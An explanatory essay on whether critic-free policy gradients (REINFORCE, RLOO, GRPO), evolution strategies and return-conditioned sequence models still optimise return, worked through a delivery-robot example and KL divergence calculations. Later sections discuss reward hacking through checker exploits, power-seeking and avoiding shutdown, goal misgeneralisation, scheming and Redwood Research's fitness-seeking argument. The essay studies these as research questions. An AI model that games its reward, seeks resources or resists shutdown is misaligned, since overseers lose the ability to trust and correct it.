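# Whether removing explicit return maximisation removes goal-directed and instrumental behaviour

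## What is removed when an agent stops maximising return?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from a numerical reward. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual aim as a rule of behaviour that maximises expected return, where return is the total reward the system collects. Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from that aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard worry that a system competently pursuing a goal may also pursue resources and its own preservation, because these help with many goals.

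Several common ways of building agents leave out part of the machinery that maximises return. Some never estimate future reward. Others train a model to predict recorded actions and then prompt it for a good result, or draw a few plans and keep the best, or copy a human. Some of the resulting agents may not seek return, and so may have no use for resources that help to get it. Whether this is true of a particular agent depends on what the engineers took out and whether another part of the system does the same job.

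### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a robot leaves a depot to deliver a parcel. Its state is whatever matters about its situation at a given moment, such as its location and remaining charge. An action is a move it can make, such as turning onto the canal path. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot receives a reward of 20 for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for every minute of the trip. The return is the total reward over the trip.

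The high street takes 11 minutes, so it returns 9. The ring road takes 15 minutes and returns 5. The canal path usually takes 8 minutes and returns 12, but on one day in four the lift bridge is up, so the trip takes 16 minutes and returns 4. The canal path's average return is 10.

A value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state or an action. An accurate one assigns 10 to the canal path. The depot's value depends on which route is taken next. If the company's human couriers take the canal path on 20% of trips, the high street on 50% and the ring road on 30%, the depot's value under their policy is 8. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write this average as J(π), the expected return of a policy π. A return maximiser looks for the policy with the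 highest J, which here is to take the canal path every time.

The value function helps engineers find that policy, but the robot doesn't need it to follow the policy. Course slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) call the policy the core of the system because "it alone is sufficient to determine behavior". If the robot acts from a separate policy, the company could delete the value function after training and the robot would drive exactly as before. So we can't tell what the policy does from the fact that the robot has no value function, which describes how the engineers arrived at the policy.

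### Where the optimisation can sit

Suppose the company wants quick deliveries. It can build that preference into the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the policy to improve. The robot tries routes, and each update makes the high-return routes more likely. Or the company can build the preference into the run-time rule, which turns what the robot has learned into an action. A robot that compares the estimated values of its routes at the depot door and takes the route with the highest estimate is maximising at that moment, whatever its training objective was.

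The preference can also come from the training data. If the company pays its couriers a bonus for speed and then trains the robot to copy them, the robot learns from behaviour the couriers have already optimised for speed. The last place the preference can enter is a filter on outputs. The robot proposes several routes, a separate scorer ranks them, and the robot takes only the top one.

The main families of method combine these four places differently.

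| Method family | Training objective | Run-time rule | Process behind the data | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (learns a value for each action) | Keeps: fits values to the return after the best next action | Keeps: takes the highest-valued action | Can drop: varied trials are enough | Drops |
| Actor-critic (a policy, and a critic that grades it) | Keeps: raises expected return, using the critic's estimates | Drops: samples from the policy | Keeps: the agent's own trials, which improve as it does | Drops |
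| Critic-free policy gradient | Keeps: raises expected return, using sampled returns | Drops: samples from the policy | Keeps: the agent's own trials | Drops |
| Return-conditioned model | Drops: predicts recorded actions | Keeps in another form: a prompt for high return | Depends on who made the records | Drops |
| Best-of-n planning | Drops for the planner, though the scorer may need training | Drops: draws n plans | Depends on where the planner learned | Keeps: only the top-scoring plan survives |
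| Plain imitation | Drops: predicts recorded actions | Drops: samples from the prediction | Keeps whatever the demonstrators optimised | Drops |

Going from actor-critic to a critic-free method changes very little in this table. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), which trains language models on reasoning problems, favours reward without a critic, the network that predicts reward. Instead, it samples a group of answers to one question, marks each right or wrong, and compares each mark with a quantile of the group's marks. On hard questions, where nearly every answer fails, the rare correct ones get a positive score and training makes them more likely.

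Return-conditioning is a bigger change. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from states, earlier actions and the return that followed, without fitting a value function or computing a policy gradient. At run time, the user specifies the return to aim for. In their illustration, the model trains only on random walks over a graph. When prompted for the largest return available at each node, it generates shortest paths, although none of the walks in the data were aimed at finding one. Without the return prompt, the same architecture does plain imitation, so it would mostly reproduce random walks.

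### What an observer could test

Words like "goal" and "seek" are easily misread as claims about what happens inside the machine, so it helps to define them by what an observer could check from outside.

Goal-directed behaviour adapts when circumstances change, so that it keeps bringing about the same outcome. An observer can test a delivery robot for this by closing the canal path. The robot passes if it turns round and delivers by the high street, and fails if it keeps pushing at the barrier, however fast it was the day before. The test follows the definition in Kenton and colleagues, for whom agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse on a strip of ice three squares long, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times in ten. If the cheese is there only one time in ten, and the mouse finds this out, it starts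 going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water but doesn't meet the definition, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. The mouse must find out about the change because a system can't adapt to something it has no means of detecting, and a robot that can't detect barriers could fail the test for lack of information.

Return-seeking is goal-directed behaviour whose outcome is the reward or score itself. To detect it, an observer needs a situation where the robot can score without delivering the parcel. Suppose a fault lets the robot register a delivery by driving past a scanner at the depot. Circling the scanner is reward hacking, a way of getting a high score that defeats the score's purpose, but it might just be a habit from training. If the company moves the scanner and the robot seeks it out, the evidence for return-seeking is much stronger.

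Instrumental behaviour is action that an agent takes because it helps to reach some further outcome. A robot that charges before a long trip appears to be acting instrumentally. To test this, an observer can fit a battery that lasts all week, so that the trip no longer depends on charging, and see whether the robot stops. Power-seeking is instrumental behaviour that keeps options open or gains resources useful for many outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown as examples. To test for power-seeking, an observer can vary the destination of the robot's parcel. A robot that hoards spare batteries and gate passes whatever the destination may be seeking power. A formal literature examines the rewards for which such behaviour would be optimal.

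Goal-directedness comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that starts with purely reactive behaviour, followed by systems that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect, and then systems that hold a goal within a single context. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it would achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means fully goal-directed, and 0 means no better than random. If our robot would average 8 by choosing routes at random and 10 by fully using its abilities, an actual average of 9 gives it a score of 0.5. A clumsy robot that does its best can score 1. This measure keeps researchers from mistaking incompetence for the absence of a goal, a real risk when they compare a weak imitator with a strong reward-trained model.

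*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything, the agent maximises utility optimally and its behaviour generalises perfectly to new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. These objections apply most strongly to recovering an unknown goal from scratch. The route-blocking test is more modest, since the observer names an outcome in advance and checks whether it still occurs after a particular change, and a pass is evidence only about changes of that sort.

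### The procedure and the model it produces

Asking whether an agent "still maximises return" conflates two questions: whether the training procedure still pushes behaviour towards high return, and whether the resulting model pursues outcomes in situations it was not trained on.

Kenton and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They count the reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The learned policy, frozen after training, is in general not an agent by their definition, because it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They compare it to a thermostat. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. There can be exceptions, since a frozen policy can reroute around a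 closed road without retraining if its input includes the closure and it learned how to use such information.

A robot's training objective does not settle whether its behaviour is goal-directed. A robot trained by trial and error to maximise return on three fixed routes may learn only "left at the depot, straight on, stop", and would then fail at the first barrier. Another robot might be trained to copy couriers who found their way round roadworks, with no reference to return at any step. If it has learned how the couriers reroute, and not only their usual turns, it will deliver by a street that appears nowhere in the records.

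A model can also pursue an outcome other than the one its training rewarded. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and others in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training, boxes outnumbered keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, but the agent still competently collected more keys than it could use. Although the training procedure was designed to maximise return, the agent's behaviour in the test was directed, by any ordinary standard, at a goal other than return.

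Some agents' goals are visible in their design. PlaNet, an example from Ngo and colleagues, generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the reward with a learned reward model. A single network without these separate parts might do something similar within its weights, and in 2022 Ngo and colleagues called the extent to which networks do this an important open question. Researchers have since begun to look inside networks, as in the 2026 evaluation of language-model agents, which probes for goal-relevant representations without assuming a particular reward.

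### Measuring the pressure

The procedure question needs a common scale, because "some optimisation remains" could describe almost anything in the table. The usual choice is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it for a new policy q and a reference policy p as

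D(q‖p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of ln [q(y) / p(y)].

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) states that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The reference here is the base distribution, which describes what the model would do before any conditioning, selection or reward training.

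Conditioning on an event of base probability p discards every output outside the event and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by 1/p. The log ratio of new to old probability is then −ln p for every remaining output, so the divergence is −ln p nats. *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference and AI* (2013) gives the same quantity as the information in learning that something of probability p is true. A robot that imitates the couriers takes the canal path 20% of the time. Conditioning it to always take that path gives a divergence of −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. A maximiser also takes the canal path every time, so its divergence from the couriers is the same.

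Conditioning on an event shifts the robot's behaviour by exactly the event's negative log probability only when the robot's own choice determines whether the event happens. Conditioning on a return of 12 selects the trips on which the couriers took the canal path and also found the bridge down. These are 15% of all trips, which gives 1.90 nats, but the robot's behaviour still shifts by only 1.61 nats. The other 0.29 nats come from the bridge being down, which the robot does not control.

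Best-of-n selection can be measured on the same scale. Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which researchers had for years treated as the exact value. If the robot draws four routes from the couriers' habits and keeps the one with the highest average return, it takes the canal path 59% of the time, and the divergence is 0.52 nats, compared with a bound of 0.64. The gap can be much larger. In Beirami and colleagues' example of a fair coin where heads is the better outcome, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the bound grows without limit as n increases.

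Saying that an agent "only conditions" is weak reassurance. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that, for any two policies that give every output some probability, conditioning one on some event yields the other. Even a heavily reward-trained model can therefore formally count as a conditioned one, so it matters which event is used and how rare it is. Conditioning on the top 1% of plans gives a distribution that diverges from the original by 4.6 nats, while conditioning on a one-in-a-trillion plan gives a divergence of 27.6 nats.

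*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates how much reward a policy can gain from those nats. In its model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the base policy's choices don't depend on reward. A policy within K nats of the base can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K). The gain is therefore at most about 3 standard deviations for 4.6 nats and about 7.4 for 27.6 nats. A second limit rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer. Optimising beyond that limit brings no further guaranteed gain and risks optimising the scorer's errors. In the paper's experiments, the law fitted closely both for best-of-n and for directly reweighting the policy.

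Methods with equal KL divergence can still differ in effect, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that, per nat of KL divergence, reinforcement learning both improved and degraded the true score more slowly than best-of-n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that training with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, typically produces far more divergence than best-of-n. Comparing methods at equal KL may therefore rank them differently than comparing them at equal reward.

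Choosing the base is the harder problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a blog post, discusses a closely related measure due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the negative logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well as one did. A commenter objects that finding the right default is most of the task, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. This objection matters for imitation. Suppose the speed bonus moves the couriers to the canal path on 95% of trips, the high street on 4% and the ring road on 1%, and the robot copies them exactly. The robot is under no optimisation pressure when measured from its own base distribution, but it has moved 1.35 nats from the couriers' habits before the bonus, and that entire shift came from the data.

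## Do policy-gradient methods without a critic still maximise expected return?

Policy-gradient methods without a critic still maximise expected return, or come close. They adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return, and the formula for that direction contains no value function. Engineers add a critic mainly to make the estimate of that direction less noisy. Some popular critic-free methods for language models optimise something slightly different from expected return, but this is because of how they rescale rewards and has little to do with the missing critic.

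### Deriving the update

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces output y, which might be a delivery route or a written answer. Let R(y) be the return from y. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y).

Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. The return from a given output doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

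∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y).

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, which has far too many possible outputs. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ ln π_θ(y) = ∇π_θ(y) / π_θ(y), and substituting for ∇π_θ(y) turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y) ∇ ln π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇ ln π_θ(y)].

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of expected return by sampling. The policy produces some outputs, each output earns a return, and the update raises the probability of each output in proportion to its return. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, note that for language models this looks much like supervised learning, except that the model generates its own training examples. Current work still starts from the same gradient, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*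 (2026) does in its analysis of a newer critic-free method.

If the output is a trip with several moves, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't depend on θ. The delivery robot can therefore learn which route is best without estimating how often the lift bridge is up.

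Suppose the robot initially chooses each route as often as the couriers do. It keeps a score for each route and chooses a route with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient for a route's score is the route's probability times its average return minus J, or p × (average return − J). For the canal path, which the couriers take on 20% of trips, this is 0.2 × (10 − 8) = +0.4. The high street's gradient is +0.5 and the ring road's is −0.9. The high street's score rises fastest at first because the robot tries that route most often. Once J passes 9, the high street's gradient turns negative and only the canal path's score keeps rising.

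### What the critic contributes

Now subtract a number b, called a baseline, from every return. As long as b doesn't depend on which output the policy happened to sample, the extra term averages to zero:

E[b ∇ ln π_θ(y)] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = b ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The baseline may depend on the question and the text so far, but not on the next token. The proof holds however bad the baseline is, so a critic that assigned the depot a value of 1,000 would not change the average update.

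A good baseline does reduce the noise, though. In the robot's case every route has a positive return, so without a baseline each trip raises the probability of the route it took, even the ring road, and the policy comes to favour the better routes only over many trips. Counting each route at its average return, the single-trip estimate of the canal path's gradient has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 14.56. A baseline of 8 leaves the mean at 0.4 and cuts the variance to 0.48. An engineer who deletes a critic that served only as a baseline will need more trips, or a baseline that takes less compute, but training will still maximise the same expected return.

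Many actor-critic methods also use the critic in a way the proof doesn't cover. They cut the sampled return short and use the critic to estimate the rest, which is known as bootstrapping. This estimate depends on the action taken, so its errors no longer cancel. If the critic overrates the far end of the ring road, training will push the robot onto the ring road until the critic improves.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested how relying on a critic affects the reward a language model earns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm in which a parameter, λ, sets how much to rely on the critic. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, and at λ = 0 its estimate replaces everything after the next step. Of the four settings they tried, λ = 1 earned the most reward, and reward fell steadily as λ fell. They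 explain that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so there is little noise for the critic to remove and relying on it adds bias without a benefit. Across their models and datasets, plain policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. These results suggest that training a language model without a critic does not weaken the pressure towards reward.

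### Using a group of answers as the baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons to train a language model without a critic. The critic is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, and at every token it has to predict a reward that usually arrives only at the last one. The alternative is to sample several answers to the same question and compare them.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. The answers are drawn independently, so this baseline doesn't depend on the answer it applies to, and the proof still holds. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In both methods, the result is the answer's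 advantage, which multiplies ∇ ln π_θ(y) in the update.

Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times, and a checker gives 1 to two of the answers and 0 to the other six. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven answers from each answer's reward, so a correct answer gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

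For this question, GRPO's advantages are about twice RLOO's, so the two updates point in the same direction. Including an answer in its own baseline always multiplies its advantage by 7/8, which a larger step size can offset. The effect of dividing by the standard deviation varies from question to question, so no single step size can offset it.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO advantages (right, wrong) | RLOO advantages (right, wrong) | GRPO relative to RLOO |
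|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −0.14 | 2.65 times |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.86, −0.29 | 2.02 times |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.57, −0.57 | 1.75 times |
| 0 or 8 | all zero | all zero | no update |

### Where GRPO departs from expected return

Davis and Recht work out how the rescaling changes the objective when rewards are 0 or 1. If p is the model's probability of answering a question correctly, REINFORCE raises the average of p over the questions, which is expected return. GRPO with large groups raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, and fine-tuning only on the correct samples raises roughly the average of ln p. All three functions increase with p, so on a single question they have the same optimum, and a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly would be optimal under any of them.

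Maximising expected return and maximising GRPO's arcsine objective can lead to different results when improving the model on one question makes it worse on another. Suppose a change to the model would raise its success rate on one question from 1% to 6% and lower it on another from 50% to 44%. Expected return would fall, because average success would drop from 25.5% to 25%. But the arcsine objective would rise by 0.29 on the first question and fall by only 0.12 on the second, so GRPO would favour the change.

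In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimate how much dividing by the standard deviation shifts the update towards very easy and very hard problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems. In the large-group limit, the division raises these problems' share of the update from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, the share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, partly because 44% of problems then produce eight identical marks and no update. The groups-of-eight figures come from a simulation in which each problem has its own single adjustable number, so learning on one problem does not affect the others.

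The largest departure I can construct from the published formulas needs rewards that vary by chance and very small groups.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two the advantages are always +1 for the better output and −1 for the worse, whatever the size of the gap. If a towpath returns 10 on three days in four and 0 on the fourth, it averages 7.5 but beats the high street's steady 9 in three pairings out of four. GRPO with groups of two would therefore train the robot to take the towpath, even though it is the worse route on average. This problem disappears with very large groups, because the advantage then compares expected rewards and only the scale differs.

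GRPO also divides each answer's update by the answer's length. In the example of eight answers, a wrong answer of 100 tokens takes a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens takes 0.00058. Liu and colleagues argue that this trains models to give longer answers when they are wrong. They trained a small Qwen model on competition maths with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. Under GRPO the answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter. This isn't reward hacking, because long wrong answers earn no reward. The same bias can occur in training with a critic, since Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

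The last departure is deliberate. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts a penalty, β times an estimate of the KL divergence from a reference model, to keep the policy near its starting point. In the standard form of such a penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(R/β), where R is the output's reward, and rescales. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, which in the standard form with 0/1 rewards would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^25, or about 72 billion, so the optimum is very nearly a pure reward maximiser. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's own penalty, once training has settled, instead acts like the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs rather than the policy's. They too conclude that the reward may dominate at 0.04. In the iterative version of GRPO, the current policy also replaces the reference at each round, so the penalty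 is measured from a model that changes during training.

Many later recipes drop the penalty. Liu and colleagues drop it because a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it but keeps the divisions by length and by standard deviation, so not all later recipes adopt the corrections.

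*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents the main variants as GRPO with one or two terms changed. DAPO, the variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* uses, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements. *ReAPO* (2026) changes the objective more explicitly, minimising the expected number of failed attempts before the first success. If attempts were independent, each with probability p of success, this number would be (1 − p)/p, which falls as p rises. ReAPO would then give hard questions far more weight than REINFORCE does, but it would still push towards success on every question.

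### Evolution strategies

Engineers can also train a policy without computing the gradient of the action probabilities. An evolution strategy makes many copies of the policy, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, runs each copy and records its return. It then moves the original parameters in the direction of the noise that went with high returns.

The REINFORCE identity explains why this works. Davis and Recht state it for any random quantity, so the quantity can be the parameters themselves. Draw them from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write each draw as μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The identity then gives

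∇_μ E[R] = E[R(μ + σε) ε] / σ.

For a policy with one parameter and σ = 0.1, if the copy with ε = +1 returns 10.4 and the copy with ε = −1 returns 9.6, the gradient estimate is (10.4 − 9.6)/2 ÷ 0.1 = 4, so the parameter should go up. Strictly, this raises the expected return averaged over the noisy copies, which approaches J as the noise shrinks. The method needs only the policy's total return, so an engineer can remove the value function and every calculation about individual actions and still maximise expected return.

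### Rewarding the wrong answers

All these methods raise the checker's score, and the checker can be wrong. Suppose that, of the two answers marked correct in the group of eight, one solved the problem and the other exploited a gap in the checker. Both receive +1.73, and nothing in the update distinguishes them, with or without a critic.

Whether the exploit or the honest solution spreads depends on how common each was at the start. If the base model finds an honest solution to a hard question once in 1,000 attempts and the exploit once in 100, the formula for the robot's routes implies that the exploit's score initially grows ten times as fast as the honest solution's. GRPO gives such questions extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when passing answers are rare.

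A KL penalty doesn't fix this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the best policy at each round of GRPO with a KL penalty and 0/1 rewards. That policy is the reference policy with the probability of every passing answer scaled up by one factor and the probability of every failing answer scaled down by another. The exploit would stay ten times as common as the honest solution as their combined probability approached 1, so a fully trained model would use the exploit in about 91% of its answers. In the limit of a weak penalty, the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on passing the check.

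With a learned reward model, the policy can also drift to outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately. Ahmadian and colleagues call the KL penalty crucial in this setting because the text becomes less coherent without it. Liu and colleagues argue for dropping the penalty because the checker is a fixed rule. A fixed rule prevents errors due to drift, but it can still have gaps from the start. How often a real run ends in hacking will depend on those gaps and on how often the base model happens to exploit them, and neither has much to do with whether the run had a critic.

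### Does the trained model want reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this conclusion about the training procedure does not carry over to the trained model. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, that learn without a model of how the world responds.

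The derivation supports his logic. In ∇J, the return only scales how strongly training reinforces the computation that produced the output. The policy need not receive the return as an input or represent it. For example, two robots might always take the canal path, one disposed to deliver parcels and the other to trigger the delivery scanner. As long as the scanner works, both have a J of 10 and the gradient does not favour either. Their behaviour differs only once a fault lets the robot trigger the scanner without delivering, so we cannot tell from a maximal J in training which robot we have.

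One objection is that the claim covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the writer gwern argued to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The question asks for proofs. No proof is necessary for designs such as PlaNet, which optimises its estimate of reward every time it acts by searching for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. But PlaNet falls outside the class Turner was describing, so it doesn't settle the matter for a language model trained with GRPO.

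The reward hacking that people also cite against Turner may be only a habit from training, like the robot's circling of the scanner. The evidence would be stronger if a model gave up a task it could complete in order to get at the score directly.

*Two notions of a goal* replies to Turner by distinguishing two processes, learning from feedback and acting towards a target state. Reward guides the learning, which produces the target states that guide action. Once a model's training has ended, only the acting continues. An agent that keeps learning while it works does both at once, as people do, so it is harder to treat reward as only part of its past.

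The most developed case for expecting reward-seeking is *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Like Turner, it starts from the fact that many motivations would produce equally high-scoring behaviour in training, and it then considers which of them training is likely to lead to. Pursuing reward is one simple goal that applies in every task, so training might reinforce it more often than a goal specific to one kind of task. It also takes less reasoning than scheming, in which a model scores well only as a means to some long-term end. A scheming model has to work out in each case that scoring well serves that end, and this reasoning might weaken if training never requires it.

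The same argument applies to several goals closely related to reward. A model might pursue reward over the whole episode, the return credited to its current action, or being selected for deployment, even when that lowers its reward. In the usual setup for language models, with one reward at the end, the first two goals produce identical behaviour. GRPO in this form gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it can't distinguish between them. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step and credits each token with the scores of the later steps. In that version the two goals can lead to different behaviour, and training could favour a model that pursues the return credited to its current action even when this makes the rest of the answer worse.

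Redwood Research describes its cases as idealised and acknowledges that training might instead produce several narrower motivations that together score just as well. The argument depends on a guess about which motivations are simple for a neural network to learn, which nobody can reliably measure. The guess is more plausible for language models than for the delivery robot, because language models have been trained on text about rewards and training before reinforcement learning starts, so they already have thoughts about reward that it can reinforce.

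Redwood Research proposes what it calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept if it believes the offer is real. It may have good reason to doubt that, since developers could interrupt the test and train against the behaviour they saw. Training against a failed test could also produce a model that distrusts such offers, or one that gives up reward now to be deployed later.

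How much power such a model would seek depends partly on how long its episodes last. If the reward arrives after one short coding task, the model has little time to use extra resources to increase it. If the model treats an entire deployment as one episode, gaining control over the people and machines that determine its reward could be worth the effort.

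## Does prompting a sequence model for a high return make it optimise return?

Prompting for a high return makes a sequence model copy the actions that preceded high returns in its training data. If the environment has no randomness and the data include the best possible return, this amounts to maximising return. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the same prompt can lead the model to gamble even when a certain option has a higher average return. Trained models also tend to follow the prompt only loosely, and several proposed fixes reintroduce a value estimate.

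### Predicting actions from returns

Upside-down reinforcement learning trains a model to take a return and predict the action, the reverse of a critic, which predicts the return from an action. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber and to Aviral Kumar and colleagues, who both published it in 2019.

Decision Transformer is the best-known version. Chen and colleagues write each recorded episode as a sequence of triples, each containing a return-to-go, a state and an action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, so engineers can fill it in only after the episode ends. Suppose a courier takes the high street, where the first leg takes 5 minutes and the second takes 6 minutes and ends with the delivery. The rewards are −5 and 14, so the record is "9, depot, high street", then "14, junction,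 straight on".

During training, the network is given a short stretch of an episode (30 steps for most of the Atari games tested) and predicts each recorded action. When the actions come from a fixed list, the loss is the average of −ln π(a|s,g), where g is the return-to-go, so it falls as the model gives more probability to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the loss is squared error. Neither loss gives more weight to episodes with higher returns, so a trip that returned 4 counts as much as one that returned 12, and the model learns to predict the actions in both.

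At run time, the program subtracts each reward from the user's target return before the model predicts the next action. If a robot prompted for 9 receives a total reward of −5 on the first leg of the high street, its target rises to 14.

Subtracting each reward from the target return makes the agent behave differently from a maximiser. Suppose the user asks for a return of 10 and the agent happens to collect a reward of 9 on its first step. The target is now 1, so the model predicts the actions that preceded a return of 1 in its training data, whereas a maximiser would go on collecting as much reward as it could.

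### The policy that training approximates

Let β(a|s) be the policy that produced the data, which serves as the base distribution here. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to write the model's policy as

π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

Here P(g|s,a) is the probability that the return will be g if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the data-collecting policy. P(g|s) is the same probability averaged over that policy's actions. The prompt therefore multiplies each action's base probability by the ratio of P(g|s,a) to P(g|s), so an action becomes more likely if g follows it more often than average.

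The policy still contains information about value, although no separate network estimates it. Rearranging the formula gives P(g|s,a) = π(a|s,g) · P(g|s) / β(a|s). This is a full distribution over returns, and its average is the value a critic would assign to the action under β. Chen and colleagues found similar information in a Decision Transformer that they also trained to predict return, on a task where the agent must pick up a key to be rewarded at a door later. The model's predicted chance of success changed during the episode, depending on whether the agent had picked up the key.

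The formula leaves out the value of behaving better than β. Q-learning estimates the return after the best next action, whereas P(g|s,a) describes what happens if the agent keeps acting as the data collectors did.

### A case without luck

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions that always return 0, 5 and 10, and the data-collecting policy takes them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Each P(g|s,a) is then either 0 or 1, so the prompt removes the actions that don't fit it.

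| Prompt | Chance of 0, 5, 10 | Average return | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0 nats |
| At least 5 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 nats |
| Exactly 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 2.4 nats |
| Exactly 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 4.6 nats |

Asking for a return of 10 makes the rarest action 100 times as likely and leads to the same choice a maximiser would make. Asking for exactly 5 takes slightly more optimisation pressure than asking for at least 5, but gives a lower average return because it rules out the best action. A user who wants the maximum return has to know what it is and ask for it.

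Return-conditioning in this setting is close to imitating only the good episodes. Chen and colleagues compared the two on robot-control data, with scores scaled so that 100 is expert level. Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, and plain imitation of the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7. On Atari games, where they had much less data, learning from all the episodes helped. On Breakout, with scores scaled so that 100 is the level of a professional player, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and imitating the top 10% scored 28.5.

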